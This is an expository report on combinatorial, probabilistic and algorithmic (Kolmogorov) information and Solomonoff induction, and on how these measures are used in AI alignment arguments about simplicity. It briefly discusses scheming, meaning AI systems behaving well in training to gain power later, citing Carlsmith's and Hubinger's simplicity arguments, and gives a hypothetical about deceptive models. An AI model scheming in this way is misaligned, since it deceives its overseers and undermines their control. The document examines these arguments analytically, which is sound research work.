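# Combinatorial, probabilistic and algorithmic information in arguments about AI alignment

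## Three definitions of information

Information theory is the branch of mathematics that measures information, most often in bits. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, borrows heavily from it. Alignment writers call one goal "simpler" than another, estimate how many bits human values take up, or describe learning as compression. These claims can refer to three different quantities. Combinatorial information depends on how many possibilities there are, probabilistic information on how likely they are, and algorithmic information on the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

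The sentence "training prefers simple models" can have a different meaning under each definition. Training is the automatic adjustment of a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network does well at some task. In the combinatorial sense, the sentence means that training tends to end in behaviours that a great many weight settings produce. Specifying such a behaviour takes few bits, because requiring it rules out only a modest share of the possible settings. In the probabilistic sense, the sentence means that training yields some models with higher probability than others, and the probable ones are called simple, which makes the sentence nearly true by definition. In the algorithmic sense, it means that a programmer could reproduce what the trained network does in a short piece of ordinary code. This is a factual claim about training, and it could be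 false even where many weight settings give the same behaviour.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith called discussions of simplicity "often problematically vague" in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a longer study of whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He distinguished the length of an algorithm rewritten as code from the number of weights a network uses for it. He distinguished both from "trivial simplicity", which is just another name for a high prior probability (the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the data).

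The division into combinatorial, probabilistic and algorithmic information dates from a 1965 paper by the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (English translation, 1968). The paper described the first two measures, which were already in use, and proposed the third. It is very compressed, at nine pages in Russian, and Simon DeDeo wrote in *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete* that few papers are "as misread and misunderstood by outsiders". A good way to avoid misreading it is to check what each definition takes as input every time it is used.

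### Counting possibilities

The combinatorial definition assigns log₂ N bits of information to a finite set of N possibilities. This is the number of times one can halve the set before a single possibility remains, so eight possibilities make 3 bits. Kolmogorov's example was a word that consists of k digits that are each 0 or 1, plus a single 2. With k = 7, there are eight places for the 2 and 128 ways to fill the other places, which makes 1,024 possible words, or 10 bits.

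The conditional version takes two variables, x and y, and a list of the pairs of values that can occur together. Once x is known, y can take only the values paired with it. The logarithm of their number is the conditional entropy of y, and the information x conveys about y is the original entropy of y minus this conditional entropy. Suppose y is a whole number from 1 to 8 and x is the answer to "is it 8?". The entropy of y is 3 bits. A "yes" leaves one possibility and so conveys all 3 bits. A "no" leaves seven, whose logarithm is about 2.81, and so conveys about 0.19 bits. The information conveyed is never negative, because learning x can rule out values of y but cannot add any.

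Kolmogorov stressed the "logical independence" of counting from assumptions about probability. He supported this with an example that looks probabilistic. Suppose all that anyone knows about a long message is that its letters occur with frequencies that are uneven to at least some stated degree. One can count the messages that fit this description without assuming that a random source produced them. For messages of n letters, the logarithm of the count is roughly n times a constant h, the same h that a probabilistic treatment would give, so about nh binary digits are enough to send any of them.

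Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) compare the probabilistic and algorithmic theories in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, and remark that counting "amounts to the assumption of a uniform distribution". This is right as arithmetic, because N equally likely outcomes also give log₂ N. But Kolmogorov's point still holds, because one can count the possibilities without believing that they are equally likely. Anyone who moves from a count to a forecast has to add that belief as a premise.

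The count depends entirely on the choice of set. Kolmogorov cited an estimate by two colleagues, M. Ratner and N. Svetlova, of how many Russian texts one could compose from the words of a standard dictionary following only the rules of grammar. It came to about 1.9 bits per character. Experiments in which people guessed how a literary text would continue gave a figure for literature of no more than 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. Kolmogorov found the gap natural, since literary texts have to meet requirements beyond grammar.

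### Weighing them by probability

The probabilistic device takes a distribution, meaning a list of outcomes with their probabilities. It is the basis of the theory of communication that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. Two numbers come out of it, and people often run them together. The surprisal of one outcome is log₂(1/p), where p is its probability: an event with a chance of 1 in 8 has 3 bits of surprisal, and a certain event has none. The Shannon entropy is the average surprisal over the whole distribution,

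H = Σ p log₂(1/p).

A coin that comes up "one" 10% of the time gives 3.32 bits of surprisal when it does and 0.152 bits when it doesn't. The average of these, weighted by probability, is the coin's entropy, 0.469 bits per toss. The entropy of N outcomes is greatest when all are equally likely, and then equals log₂ N bits.

Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, not of a single outcome. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long and complex the messages are. The receiver already knows both possible messages and only needs to learn which one was sent.

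For a pair of variables the central quantity is mutual information, the average amount by which learning X reduces the entropy of Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information between X and Y is symmetric and never negative. Kolmogorov noticed, however, that it is non-negative only on average. The information that a particular outcome of one variable carries about the other can be negative, which he called a paradox.

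Grünwald and Vitányi give an example in which an observation conveys negative information, illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose a machine's gauge reads "normal" 90% of the time, and a normal reading guarantees that the machine works. The other 10% of the time the gauge reads "odd", and the machine is then as likely to be broken as not. Before a reading, the chance that the machine is broken is 5%, and the entropy of whether it is broken is 0.29 bits. After an odd reading, the entropy is 1 bit. The odd reading has therefore conveyed 0.29 − 1, or about −0.71 bits, and an engineer who sees it is less sure than before. A normal reading conveys 0.29 bits, and the average over both readings, weighted by their probabilities, is about 0.19 bits, which is positive. Kolmogorov concluded that only this average is a true measure of information in the probabilistic theory.

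His larger doubt was about where the distribution comes from. He had no objection to using probabilities for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, since there are many of them, they are loosely related, and their observed frequencies can serve as probabilities. But he questioned what it could mean to ask how much information *War and Peace* contains. Someone would have to place the novel in a set of "possible novels" and give each a probability, or treat its scenes as a random sequence in which each scene soon loses its connection with the earlier ones. He thought neither was reasonable, and had similar doubts about the information in heredity. The counting approach does no better with a single book. Shen (2014) observes in *Algorithmic information theory* that Dostoevsky wrote at most 16 novels, and that it would be absurd to conclude that *The Brothers Karamazov* contains at most 4 bits.

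### Code lengths and probabilities

The probabilistic and algorithmic definitions of information both depend on the theory of prefix-free codes. A code assigns each message a string of zeros and ones, called its code word. In a prefix-free code, no code word is the beginning of another. For example, the words 0, 10, 110 and 111 form a prefix-free code. A receiver who gets 0111100 can split it only into 0, 111, 10 and 0, and knows that each word is over as soon as its last digit arrives.

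This property puts a limit on how many short words a code can have. If the lengths of the words are L₁, L₂ and so on, then

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality, which Péter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) prove by matching each code word to an interval. When the numbers between 0 and 1 are written in binary, those whose digits after the point begin with a given code word of length L form an interval of length 2^(−L). The word 10, for instance, corresponds to the interval from 0.5 to 0.75. Since no code word is the beginning of another, the intervals do not overlap, so their total length is at most 1. Conversely, given any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can lay the intervals side by side, longest first, and read a prefix-free code off them.

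Each code defines a set of probabilities, in which a message whose code word has length L has probability 2^(−L). The inequality ensures that these probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder can be assigned to "no message". Conversely, each distribution defines a code, in which a message of probability p gets a word whose length is its surprisal, log₂(1/p), rounded up to a whole number. The average word length of such a code is within one bit of the entropy, and no prefix-free code can have an average below the entropy.

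So length L matches probability 2^(−L), and one can translate any statement about short descriptions into one about high probabilities. Many errors come from this translation. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that it is "nothing more than a formal correspondence", since anyone may use a code that suits one distribution to encode messages that come from another. Suppose a researcher devises a language in which honest AI models have short descriptions and deceptive ones have long descriptions. The lengths define a valid distribution that favours honest models, but they are no evidence that training produces honest models at that rate.

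### The shortest program

The algorithmic definition applies to a single object, without a set of alternatives or a probability distribution. It requires a reference machine, which is the universal computer or programming language that runs the programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine output x and halt. The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when the machine is also given x as input. The amount of information that x conveys about y is K(y) − K(y|x). This report follows later practice and requires the programs to form a prefix-free set, a restriction that Kolmogorov's original version did not have. The restriction ensures that code lengths and probabilities match in the way just described.

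Kolmogorov illustrated the saving with a table of random digits. He made a second table by squaring each digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. The second table does not determine the first, because a 4 may have come from a 2 or an 8. Eight of the ten digits share their result with one other digit, so one bit is missing in 80% of the places. A random digit has 3.32 bits, so the second table contains about 2.52 bits about each digit of the first. Both tables are fixed, individual objects. Unlike the reading on the gauge, one such object can never convey significantly negative information about another. K(y|x) exceeds K(y) by no more than a constant, because a program can ignore its extra input.

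The American Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring information by the shortest description several years before Kolmogorov did, but his work went almost unnoticed until Kolmogorov referred to it (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery*, 2023).

An obvious worry is that a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The invariance theorem is the answer, and the whole theory rests on it. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

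|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses the fact that U is universal, so it can simulate V once it has a description of V. Let v be such a description, written in prefix-free form so that U can detect where it ends, and let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then v followed by p is a program for x on U, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of v. That length depends on the two machines and not on x. The same argument with the machines exchanged gives the other half. If the machines are Java and LISP, for example, c is the size of a Java interpreter written in LISP or of a LISP interpreter written in Java, whichever is longer.

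The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for short strings. For any string, one can build a universal machine that prints it when given the one-bit program "0". Shen therefore says it is meaningless to ask which of two strings of a dozen or so bits has the higher complexity, since the answer depends on the machine. Kolmogorov accepted that the choice of machine is arbitrary, but he supposed that "reasonable" machines would disagree by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. Whether a few hundred bits matter depends on the argument, and Carlsmith says he does not know when they would matter in arguments about AI training. The choice of machine has its own philosophical literature.

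The other limitation is that no program can compute K. If one existed, a larger program could use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first whose complexity exceeds one million bits. This larger program might take 10,000 bits, including the twenty or so needed to write down "one million". It would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. If the program for K is too long for this example, a larger threshold gives the same result, because writing the number n takes only about log₂ n bits, so the program grows much more slowly than the threshold. The argument resembles Berry's paradox, about the smallest number that nobody can describe in under some fixed number of words.

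One can still approach K from above. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2018), in *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective*, describe the procedure: run every program shorter than x for a certain number of steps, note the shortest one that has printed x, then allow more steps and repeat. The estimate falls and at some point reaches K(x), but nobody can say in advance when. A compressed file does the same job more cheaply, since its size plus that of the decompression program is an upper limit. There is no comparable way up from below. Shen cites a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, who reached the same definition independently in the 1960s: in any given system of mathematical proof there is a number M such that nobody can prove of any particular string that its complexity exceeds M, although all but finitely many strings exceed it. (Kolmogorov himself named a different drawback, that K leaves out how long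 the program takes to run.)

### One string, measured three ways

The amount of information in a string of 1,000 bits, exactly 100 of which are ones, depends on what the calculation takes as input.

| Input | Output |
| --- | --- |
| The set of all 1,000-bit strings | 1,000 bits |
| The set of 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones | 464.4 bits |
| 1,000 tosses of a fair coin | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 tosses of a coin that gives a one 10% of the time | 469.0 bits |
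| The string with a one at every tenth place, and the language Python | at most 184 bits |

There are about 6.4 × 10^139 ways to choose 100 places out of 1,000, and the second row is the base-2 logarithm of that number, 464.4. The fourth row is the entropy of 1,000 tosses, at 0.469 bits per toss. It equals the surprisal of any string with exactly 100 ones, but other strings have different surprisals. A run of 1,000 zeros, the most likely single result, has a surprisal of only 152 bits.

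The count gives 464.4 bits, 4.6 fewer than the 469.0 for the biased coin, because it takes the number of ones as known beforehand. The biased coin has about a 4.2% chance of producing exactly 100 ones, and an event with that probability has 4.6 bits of surprisal. Encoding the same string without regard to how rare the ones are takes 1,000 bits, which is the figure for the fair coin.

For the last row a short Python program is enough: print("0000000001"*100). It has 23 characters, or 184 bits at eight bits each. A cleverer program might be shorter, so 184 is only an upper limit.

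Most strings with 100 ones have no such program. *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (Kolmogorov, 1968) points out that any of them can be described by its length, its number of ones, and its position in the list of all strings that share both. The position takes about 464 bits, the number of ones about 10 more, and the instructions for decoding a constant amount. Few of the strings have a much shorter description. By the Kraft inequality, at most 2^444 strings have programs of 444 bits or fewer, which is less than one in a million of the strings with 100 ones. The regular string is one of these exceptions if Python is the reference machine. Its count is still 464.4 and its surprisal under the 10% coin is still 469.0, the same as for any other string of that length with 100 ones.

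The choice of machine matters at this size, since a constant of a few hundred bits could cancel out the whole difference. The difference is too large for that when the strings are longer. For a million bits with 100,000 ones, the count rises to about 469,000 bits, while the program for the regular string needs three more characters and grows to 208 bits.

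## Where the three measures agree and where they differ

For nearly all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones, the three measures differ by at most about ten bits, apart from a constant in the length of the program. The string with a one at every tenth place is an exception, because its shortest program may be much shorter than the other two measures. Both facts follow from general theorems that convert one kind of information into another. Each conversion fails if its theorem's condition is not met.

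### From probabilities to counts

Suppose someone makes n independent draws from a distribution with entropy H. If n is large, nearly all the probability lies on about 2^(nH) sequences, each with a probability of roughly 2^(−nH). Information theorists call these the typical sequences.

The proof starts from the fact that the probabilities of independent draws multiply, so their surprisals add. By the law of large numbers, the average surprisal per draw settles near its expected value, H. For a small margin ε, a sequence of n draws is typical if its surprisal is between n(H − ε) and n(H + ε). For large n, the sequence drawn is almost certain to be typical. Each typical sequence has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+ε)), and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(n(H+ε)) typical sequences. Each also has a probability of at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), so it takes almost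 2^(n(H−ε)) of them to make up nearly all the probability.

In 1,000 tosses of the 10% coin, the number of ones falls between 81 and 119 about 96% of the time. Strings in this range have surprisals from 409 to 529 bits. There are fewer than 2^530 of them, less than one part in 2^470 of all strings of that length. Their probabilities are "roughly equal" only in a loose sense, since the most probable string in the range is about 2^120 times as probable as the least probable. The spread in surprisal shrinks relative to n as n grows. In a million tosses, the surprisal is within about 2,000 bits of 469,000, a deviation of 0.4%, also about 96% of the time.

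Kolmogorov obtained the same figure without a random source by counting messages according to their letter frequencies. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove a precise version of this result for words of n letters in which each letter occurs a fixed number of times. The logarithm of the number of such words differs from nH by a term that grows only like log n. The proof expresses the number of words as a ratio of factorials and applies Stirling's approximation.

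The draws need not be fully independent. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff note that Shannon's coding results extend to ergodic sources, in which any long run shows the statistics of the source as a whole. The conversion fails when a random choice at the start fixes the statistics of the whole run. Suppose someone picks either a fair coin or the 10% coin at random, then tosses that coin 1,000 times. The entropy of the result is about 735 bits, but hardly any sequence has a surprisal near 735, because sequences from the fair coin have about 1,001 bits and those from the 10% coin have about 470.

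### From probabilities to programs

Let P be a distribution that some program can compute, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that

0 ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + c,

where the constant c depends only on the reference machine. The average complexity of a draw is therefore never below the entropy, and it exceeds the entropy by at most the cost of describing the distribution.

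The lower limit holds because the shortest programs form a prefix-free code, and no prefix-free code has an average length below the entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi derive the upper limit from the coding theorem, which ties K to algorithmic probability, but there is also a direct argument. A program for x can consist of the shortest program for P, a fixed routine that builds the code matching P, and the code word for x. The code word is at most one bit longer than the surprisal of x, so for every x

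K(x) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + K(P) + c.

Averaging over x gives the upper limit.

This last inequality holds for every outcome, whereas the lower limit holds only on average. A string can have a complexity far below its surprisal, as the regular string does, but large shortfalls are rare. If K(x) is more than m bits below the surprisal of x, then P(x) is less than 2^(−K(x)) × 2^(−m). By the Kraft inequality, the numbers 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1, so all such strings together have a probability below 2^(−m).

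The term K(P) is small for a coin with a simple bias, but it can also be much larger than the entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a distribution that gives probability 1 to a single string of n bits whose complexity exceeds n. Its entropy is zero, but its average complexity is more than n. The theorem still holds because P is itself complex, since anyone with a program for P can find the string by checking strings until they reach the one with probability 1. If the machine receives P as extra input, the gap between average complexity and entropy shrinks to a constant. Entropy thus measures what remains to be communicated between people who already know the distribution, while K also counts the information needed to describe the distribution.

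The same extra length must be counted when someone argues that an AI model must have a short program because training is likely to produce it. The bound on K(x) then includes the length of a description of the training process, including its data. That description can be long, so even a model that training is almost certain to produce may have no short program.

The binary digits of pi show how far the complexity of a single string can fall below the average. The bound on shortfalls implies that a million tosses of a fair coin have less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a string with a complexity below 999,980 bits. The first million binary digits of pi need only a fixed program that computes pi, plus the number of digits wanted. Grünwald and Vitányi estimate that log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits are enough to specify a number n, which is about 29 bits when n is one million. Yet both strings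 have a surprisal of exactly one million bits under the fair coin.

Shen notes that if 1,000 coin tosses matched the first 1,000 binary digits of pi, people would suspect a trick even if the possibility had never occurred to them before. That sequence has the same probability as any other, 2^(−1000), but it is simple and most others are not. Checking frequencies would not always expose the trick. Shen's example is the Champernowne sequence, which lists the whole numbers in binary (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) without gaps. A short program can print it, yet in the long run every block of a given length occurs equally often, as in fair coin tosses. The output of a pseudorandom number generator can also pass for coin tosses.

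### From counts to programs

If x belongs to a finite set S, then

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + c,

where |S| is the number of members and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists them all and halts. To describe x, one can give the program for S and then the position of x in the list. The position takes log₂|S| bits, rounded up, and the machine knows where it ends because it can count the list.

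The bound is false without K(S). For the set of Dostoevsky's 16 novels, the logarithm of the size is only 4 bits, but a program that lists the set has to contain the text of all 16 in compressed form. Including K(S) therefore makes the bound for *The Brothers Karamazov* at least about as large as the novel's own complexity.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a member of a large set may still be simple. But Semenov and colleagues quote Kolmogorov's 1965 paper as saying that if a set has N members and the program for it is negligibly short compared with log₂ N, then almost all members have a complexity close to log₂ N. Kolmogorov suggested calling these members "random" and thought they might provide a new basis for probability theory.

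### Separating structure from noise

A high complexity does not show whether a string is intricate or merely noisy. Kolmogorov proposed a way to tell the difference in talks in Tallinn in 1973 and Moscow in 1974. Little evidence of the proposal survives beyond a short abstract and a photograph of him at the blackboard. For a string x, the Kolmogorov structure function is

h_x(k) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k.

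The set S is a model of x, and the function shows how small a set containing x can be if k bits are enough to specify it.

Let x again be a string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones in random places, and ignore constants. With just enough bits to state the length, the best set is all 1,000-bit strings, and h_x is 1,000. About 10 more bits are enough to state the number of ones, which reduces h_x to 464. After that, each further bit can only halve the set, for instance by giving the first binary digit of x's position in a list of the set's members, so h_x falls by one bit for each bit added. It reaches zero when the set contains only x.

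By the bound above, k + h_x(k) can't be less than K(x) by more than a constant. A set that reaches this limit is a sufficient statistic for x, which means that a description naming the set and then the position of x in it is as short as the best description of any kind. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) defines the sophistication of x as the complexity of the simplest such set. In the example, this is the number of bits needed to state the length and the number of ones, and the remaining 464 bits are noise.

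A string of coin tosses has low sophistication because its simplest sufficient set is all strings of that length. A very regular string also has low sophistication, because its K(x) is small and sophistication cannot exceed K(x) by more than a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of astronomical observations, where the laws of gravity and the starting positions are the structure and the measurement errors are the noise. They also describe sending a picture of rain over a narrow channel. The sender transmits only the information that it is raining, and the receiver draws the drops at random.

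A good model should also make x look like an ordinary member of the set. The randomness deficiency, log₂|S| − K(x|S), measures how far x is from ordinary. A set can pass this test and still be a bad model. Semenov and colleagues take two unrelated random strings x and y, each n bits long. In the set {x, y}, the string x is ordinary, but describing the set takes about 2n bits, twice as many as describing x. The main theorem of the field rules out such conflicts for the best models. To within logarithmic terms, the smallest set containing x that can be specified with k bits is also the one in which x looks most ordinary.

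Shannon's theory has no direct counterpart to the structure function of a single string, but it does have one to the average of these functions. His theory of lossy compression gives the smallest average error achievable with k bits. Grünwald and Vitányi show that for simple random sources, this error, as a function of k, matches the average of the structure functions. For n tosses of a fair coin, both are close to n − k. The average does not show which strings have structure functions that differ from it. Grünwald and Vitányi also know of no direct counterpart in Shannon's theory to the best achievable randomness deficiency.

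Some strings have a sophistication close to their full complexity, so nothing simpler than the strings themselves accounts for them. Such strings probably never occur in practice. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) proves that the total k + h_x(k) is flat for every string that has little information in common with the halting sequence, the uncomputable record of which programs halt. The paper concludes that the theory is not about strings in the physical world, and that two-part descriptions are useful only with a restricted class of models.

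The earlier result about shortfalls helps explain this. If a random process with a short description P produces x, then K(x) is very unlikely to be far below the surprisal of x under P. A description of P followed by the code word for x is therefore close to the shortest possible description of x, so the sophistication of x is at most about K(P). If short physical laws and many chance events produced *War and Peace*, the novel has low sophistication by this definition, however much structure readers find in it.

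Sophistication is also hard to express as a single number. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) treats it as a function of a tolerance, the number of bits by which the two-part description may exceed K(x), because a slightly larger tolerance may admit a much simpler model. No program can compute the structure function, but a procedure can approach it from above, as with K.

### Inequalities that hold for all three

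Entropies obey general laws, such as

2H(X,Y,Z) ≤ H(X,Y) + H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. Hammer and Shen (1998), in *A Strange Application of Kolmogorov Complexity*, study the version for three strings, with K in place of H. Hammer, Romashchenko, Shen and Vereshchagin later proved that the match is complete. A linear inequality, meaning one that only adds entropies multiplied by fixed numbers, holds for all random variables if and only if it holds for the complexities of all strings, up to an error proportional to log n, where n is the total length of the strings.

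We can get from complexities to entropies by making many independent draws of the variables and writing the results for each variable as a string. With high probability, the complexity of each group of strings is close to the number of draws times the entropy of the matching group of variables. If we divide the inequality by the number of draws, the logarithmic error goes to zero as that number grows.

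The other direction uses all three measures. For any strings x, y and z, there are about 2^K(x,y,z) triples of strings whose complexities (single, joint and conditional) are no greater than the corresponding complexities of x, y and z. If one of these triples is chosen uniformly at random, the entropy of the choice is about K(x,y,z), and the entropy of each part of the triple is about the complexity of the corresponding part of the original. An inequality that holds for the entropies therefore also holds for the complexities, up to logarithmic terms.

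For decades, the only known laws of this kind were combinations of those in Shannon's work, until Zhang and Yeung found a new one in 1998. *Inequalities for space-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* (2020) described finding all of these laws as an important open question.

The laws can also be stated in terms of counting. Romashchenko, Shen and Vereshchagin, in *Combinatorial Interpretation of Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that every linear inequality for complexities is equivalent to a combinatorial statement. The inequality above becomes the statement that a solid body with volume V and shadows of areas V₁₂, V₁₃ and V₂₃ along the three axes satisfies V² ≤ V₁₂ × V₁₃ × V₂₃.

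The translation is not always so direct. Another law of entropy is

H(X) + H(X,Y,Z) ≤ H(X,Y) + H(X,Z).

Replacing each entropy by the logarithm of a size gives V₁ × V ≤ V₁₂ × V₁₃, where V₁ is the length of the body's shadow on the first axis, but this inequality is false. *Inequalities for entropies and dimensions* (Shen, 2022) gives a counterexample consisting of a cube and a long thin rod. Suppose the cube has sides of 100 and the rod, with length 1,000 and thickness 1, extends from it along the first axis. Then V₁ is 1,100 and V is 1,001,000, so their product is about 1.1 billion. V₁₂ and V₁₃ are 11,000 each, so their product is only 121 million. The inequality fails because the rod accounts for most of the length and the cube for most of the volume, and a count of the whole body mixes the two.

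The correct statement is that whenever log V₁₂ + log V₁₃ ≤ a + b, the body can be divided into two pieces, one whose shadow on the first axis has log-length at most a and another whose log-volume is at most b. In this example, the pieces are the cube and the rod. The inequalities for entropy and complexity hold without this division, because entropy is an average over the whole distribution and complexity concerns one point at a time.

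### Where the parallel stops

Some laws of entropy hold only under a condition, usually that certain variables are independent. They involve the conditional mutual information I(A;B|C), which is the average amount that A and B reveal about each other to someone who already knows C. Zhang and Yeung proved one such law in 1997:

if I(A;B) = 0 and I(A;B|C) = 0, then I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, show that this law does not follow directly from any unconditional inequality. They then consider its counterpart for strings. The mutual information of two strings is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y). Requiring this to be exactly zero makes no sense, because K is fixed only up to a constant. The natural substitute is to require it to be at most on the order of log n.

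The law fails with this substitute. Kaced and Romashchenko construct strings that meet both conditions to within logarithmic terms but violate the conclusion by an amount proportional to n. Three other conditional laws do carry over, but the error grows from log n to the square root of n log n. For a total length of a million bits, ignoring constants, the error rises from about 20 bits to about 4,500. They prove that no smaller error is possible for at least some of these laws.

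The laws that fail for strings also fail for limits of entropies, so they depend on their conditions holding exactly. A result proved for perfectly independent variables therefore may not hold even approximately for strings that share almost no information. Counting does not easily avoid this problem, since *Conditional Information Inequalities and Combinatorial Applications* (2015) describes conditional inequalities as a class with no clear combinatorial interpretation, although it supplies one for some of them.

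### The measures side by side

Surprisal and entropy have separate rows here because only surprisal belongs to a particular outcome.

| Measure | Input | Applies to a single object? | Computable? | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combinatorial information | A finite set | No, every member gets the same number | Yes, given a full list of the set | Which possibilities the set includes |
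| Surprisal | A distribution and one outcome | Yes, but only as a draw from that distribution | Yes, if the distribution is | The distribution |
| Shannon entropy | A distribution | No | Yes, if the distribution is computable and has finitely many outcomes | The distribution |
| Kolmogorov complexity | An object and a reference machine | Yes | No, one can only approach it from above | The machine, by up to a constant |

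## Solomonoff induction and the counting of programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string depends only on the shortest program that produces it, but infinitely many longer programs produce it too. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that uses them all. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a possible explanation of the data. It drops the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest, giving more weight to shorter programs. No computer can do this exactly, but researchers still use it as a standard for learning from data. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that they also regularly use it when trying to explain why neural networks learn so well.

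### From coin flips to predictions

Solomonoff induction uses a monotone machine, a computer that reads its program one bit at a time from left to right and writes its output the same way, without erasing anything. The program may print digits forever instead of halting. If fair coin flips supply the program's bits, the algorithmic probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x.

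A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), because each of the L flips has to match. To avoid counting anything twice, one includes only minimal programs, which no longer produce x if their last bit is missing. No minimal program is the beginning of another, so their chances simply add up:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

These probabilities form the universal prior. After x has appeared, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Suppose that the data are 0101 and that only two programs with non-negligible weight fit them. One has 6 bits and repeats 01 forever, and the other has 9 bits and prints 0101 followed by only ones. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/512, so the next bit is 0 with probability of about 8/9.

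Some programs print x and then print nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) may add up to less than M(x). Solomonoff rescaled the two so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 coming after x add up to 1. Others read the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends after x.

### Why the predictions become accurate

Suppose that the data come from a random process μ, and that some program can compute the probabilities μ gives to every string. A universal machine can imitate μ if its program begins with a description of μ. The coin flips spell out the shortest such description with probability 2^(−K(μ)), up to a constant factor, and the machine can then use the later flips as its source of randomness. So for every string x

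M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)−c) × μ(x),

where c depends only on the machine. This property is called dominance. However long the data become, M(x) never falls below the true probability by more than a fixed factor.

Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality shows that the surprisal of x under M exceeds its surprisal under μ by at most K(μ) + c bits. The surprisal of a whole string is the sum of the surprisals of its successive bits, so someone who forecasts with M instead of μ accumulates at most K(μ) + c bits of extra surprisal over any number of forecasts.

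The limit is easiest to see when the sequence involves no chance. If a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence, M gives every beginning of it a probability of at least 2^(−1000), so the total surprisal never exceeds 1,000 bits. When a guess is wrong, the actual bit had a probability of at most one half, so it adds at least 1 bit to the total surprisal. At most 1,000 guesses can therefore be wrong, even if the sequence never ends.

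For random processes, Hutter (2007) gives the corresponding bound in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. Up to a constant,

Σ E[h_t] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

Here h_t measures how far the forecast at step t is from the true probabilities. It is the sum, over all possible next symbols, of the squared difference between the square roots of the forecast and true probabilities. E is the average over the data that μ might produce. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the total expected error over the whole future is at most about 693, so the forecasts almost certainly approach the true probabilities.

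The bound assumes that μ is computable and never stops producing data, that the forecaster learns the true outcome after each forecast, and that computing time is unlimited. Hutter shows that even if μ is not computable, M still does as well as any computable forecaster, apart from a constant loss.

The bound also does not limit when the errors occur. Hutter gives the example of a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound then allows about a million errors, which makes it too weak to be useful. A second bound, on future errors, replaces K(μ) with K(μ|x), the length of the shortest description of μ given the past data x, and adds a small term for the length of x. After the first picture, "the same again" is a short description, so the second bound allows only a few more errors.

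Some of M's forecasts are odd. After n ones in a row, M gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), ignoring constant factors. This is at most 1/n for most n, but larger when n has a short description. If each one stands for a sunrise, M gives the sun a higher probability of failing to rise on day 2^20 than on an ordinary day around that time, because a short program can print ones until position 2^20 and then switch.

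### Where the preference for short programs comes from

The factor 2^(−L) gives long programs less weight. Lucius Bushnaq (2025), in *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, asked whether short programs would outweigh long ones even without this factor, because they have more versions. Suppose one prediction comes from a program of 1,000 bits and a rival prediction from a program of 2,000 bits. Adding 1,000 bits of "dead code", which never runs, makes the shorter program as long as its rival. Apart from a few bits that mark where the dead code starts and ends, these added bits can take any values. Nearly 2^1000 programs of 2,000 bits therefore make the first prediction, while only one makes the second.

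There are 1,048,576 programs of exactly 20 bits. If a behaviour needs a core of 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 32,768 of these programs produce it (ignoring the markers). A behaviour with a core of 10 bits has 1,024 programs. If all the programs are equally likely, the two behaviours have probabilities of 1/32 and 1/1,024, or 2^(−5) and 2^(−10). These are Solomonoff's weights, although the calculation includes no penalty for length.

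Hutter had used the same count to define M. He padded all programs to a common length, took the fraction whose output begins with x, and let the length grow without limit. A monotone machine doesn't need markers because it never reads the padding. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, uses this way of counting infinite bitstrings in an argument about schemers.

All three measures of information agree in this case. Fixing a core of L bits reduces the number of possible programs by a factor of 2^L, which is L bits of combinatorial information. If the programs are equally likely, finding that core at random has L bits of surprisal. The core's length as a program is also L bits.

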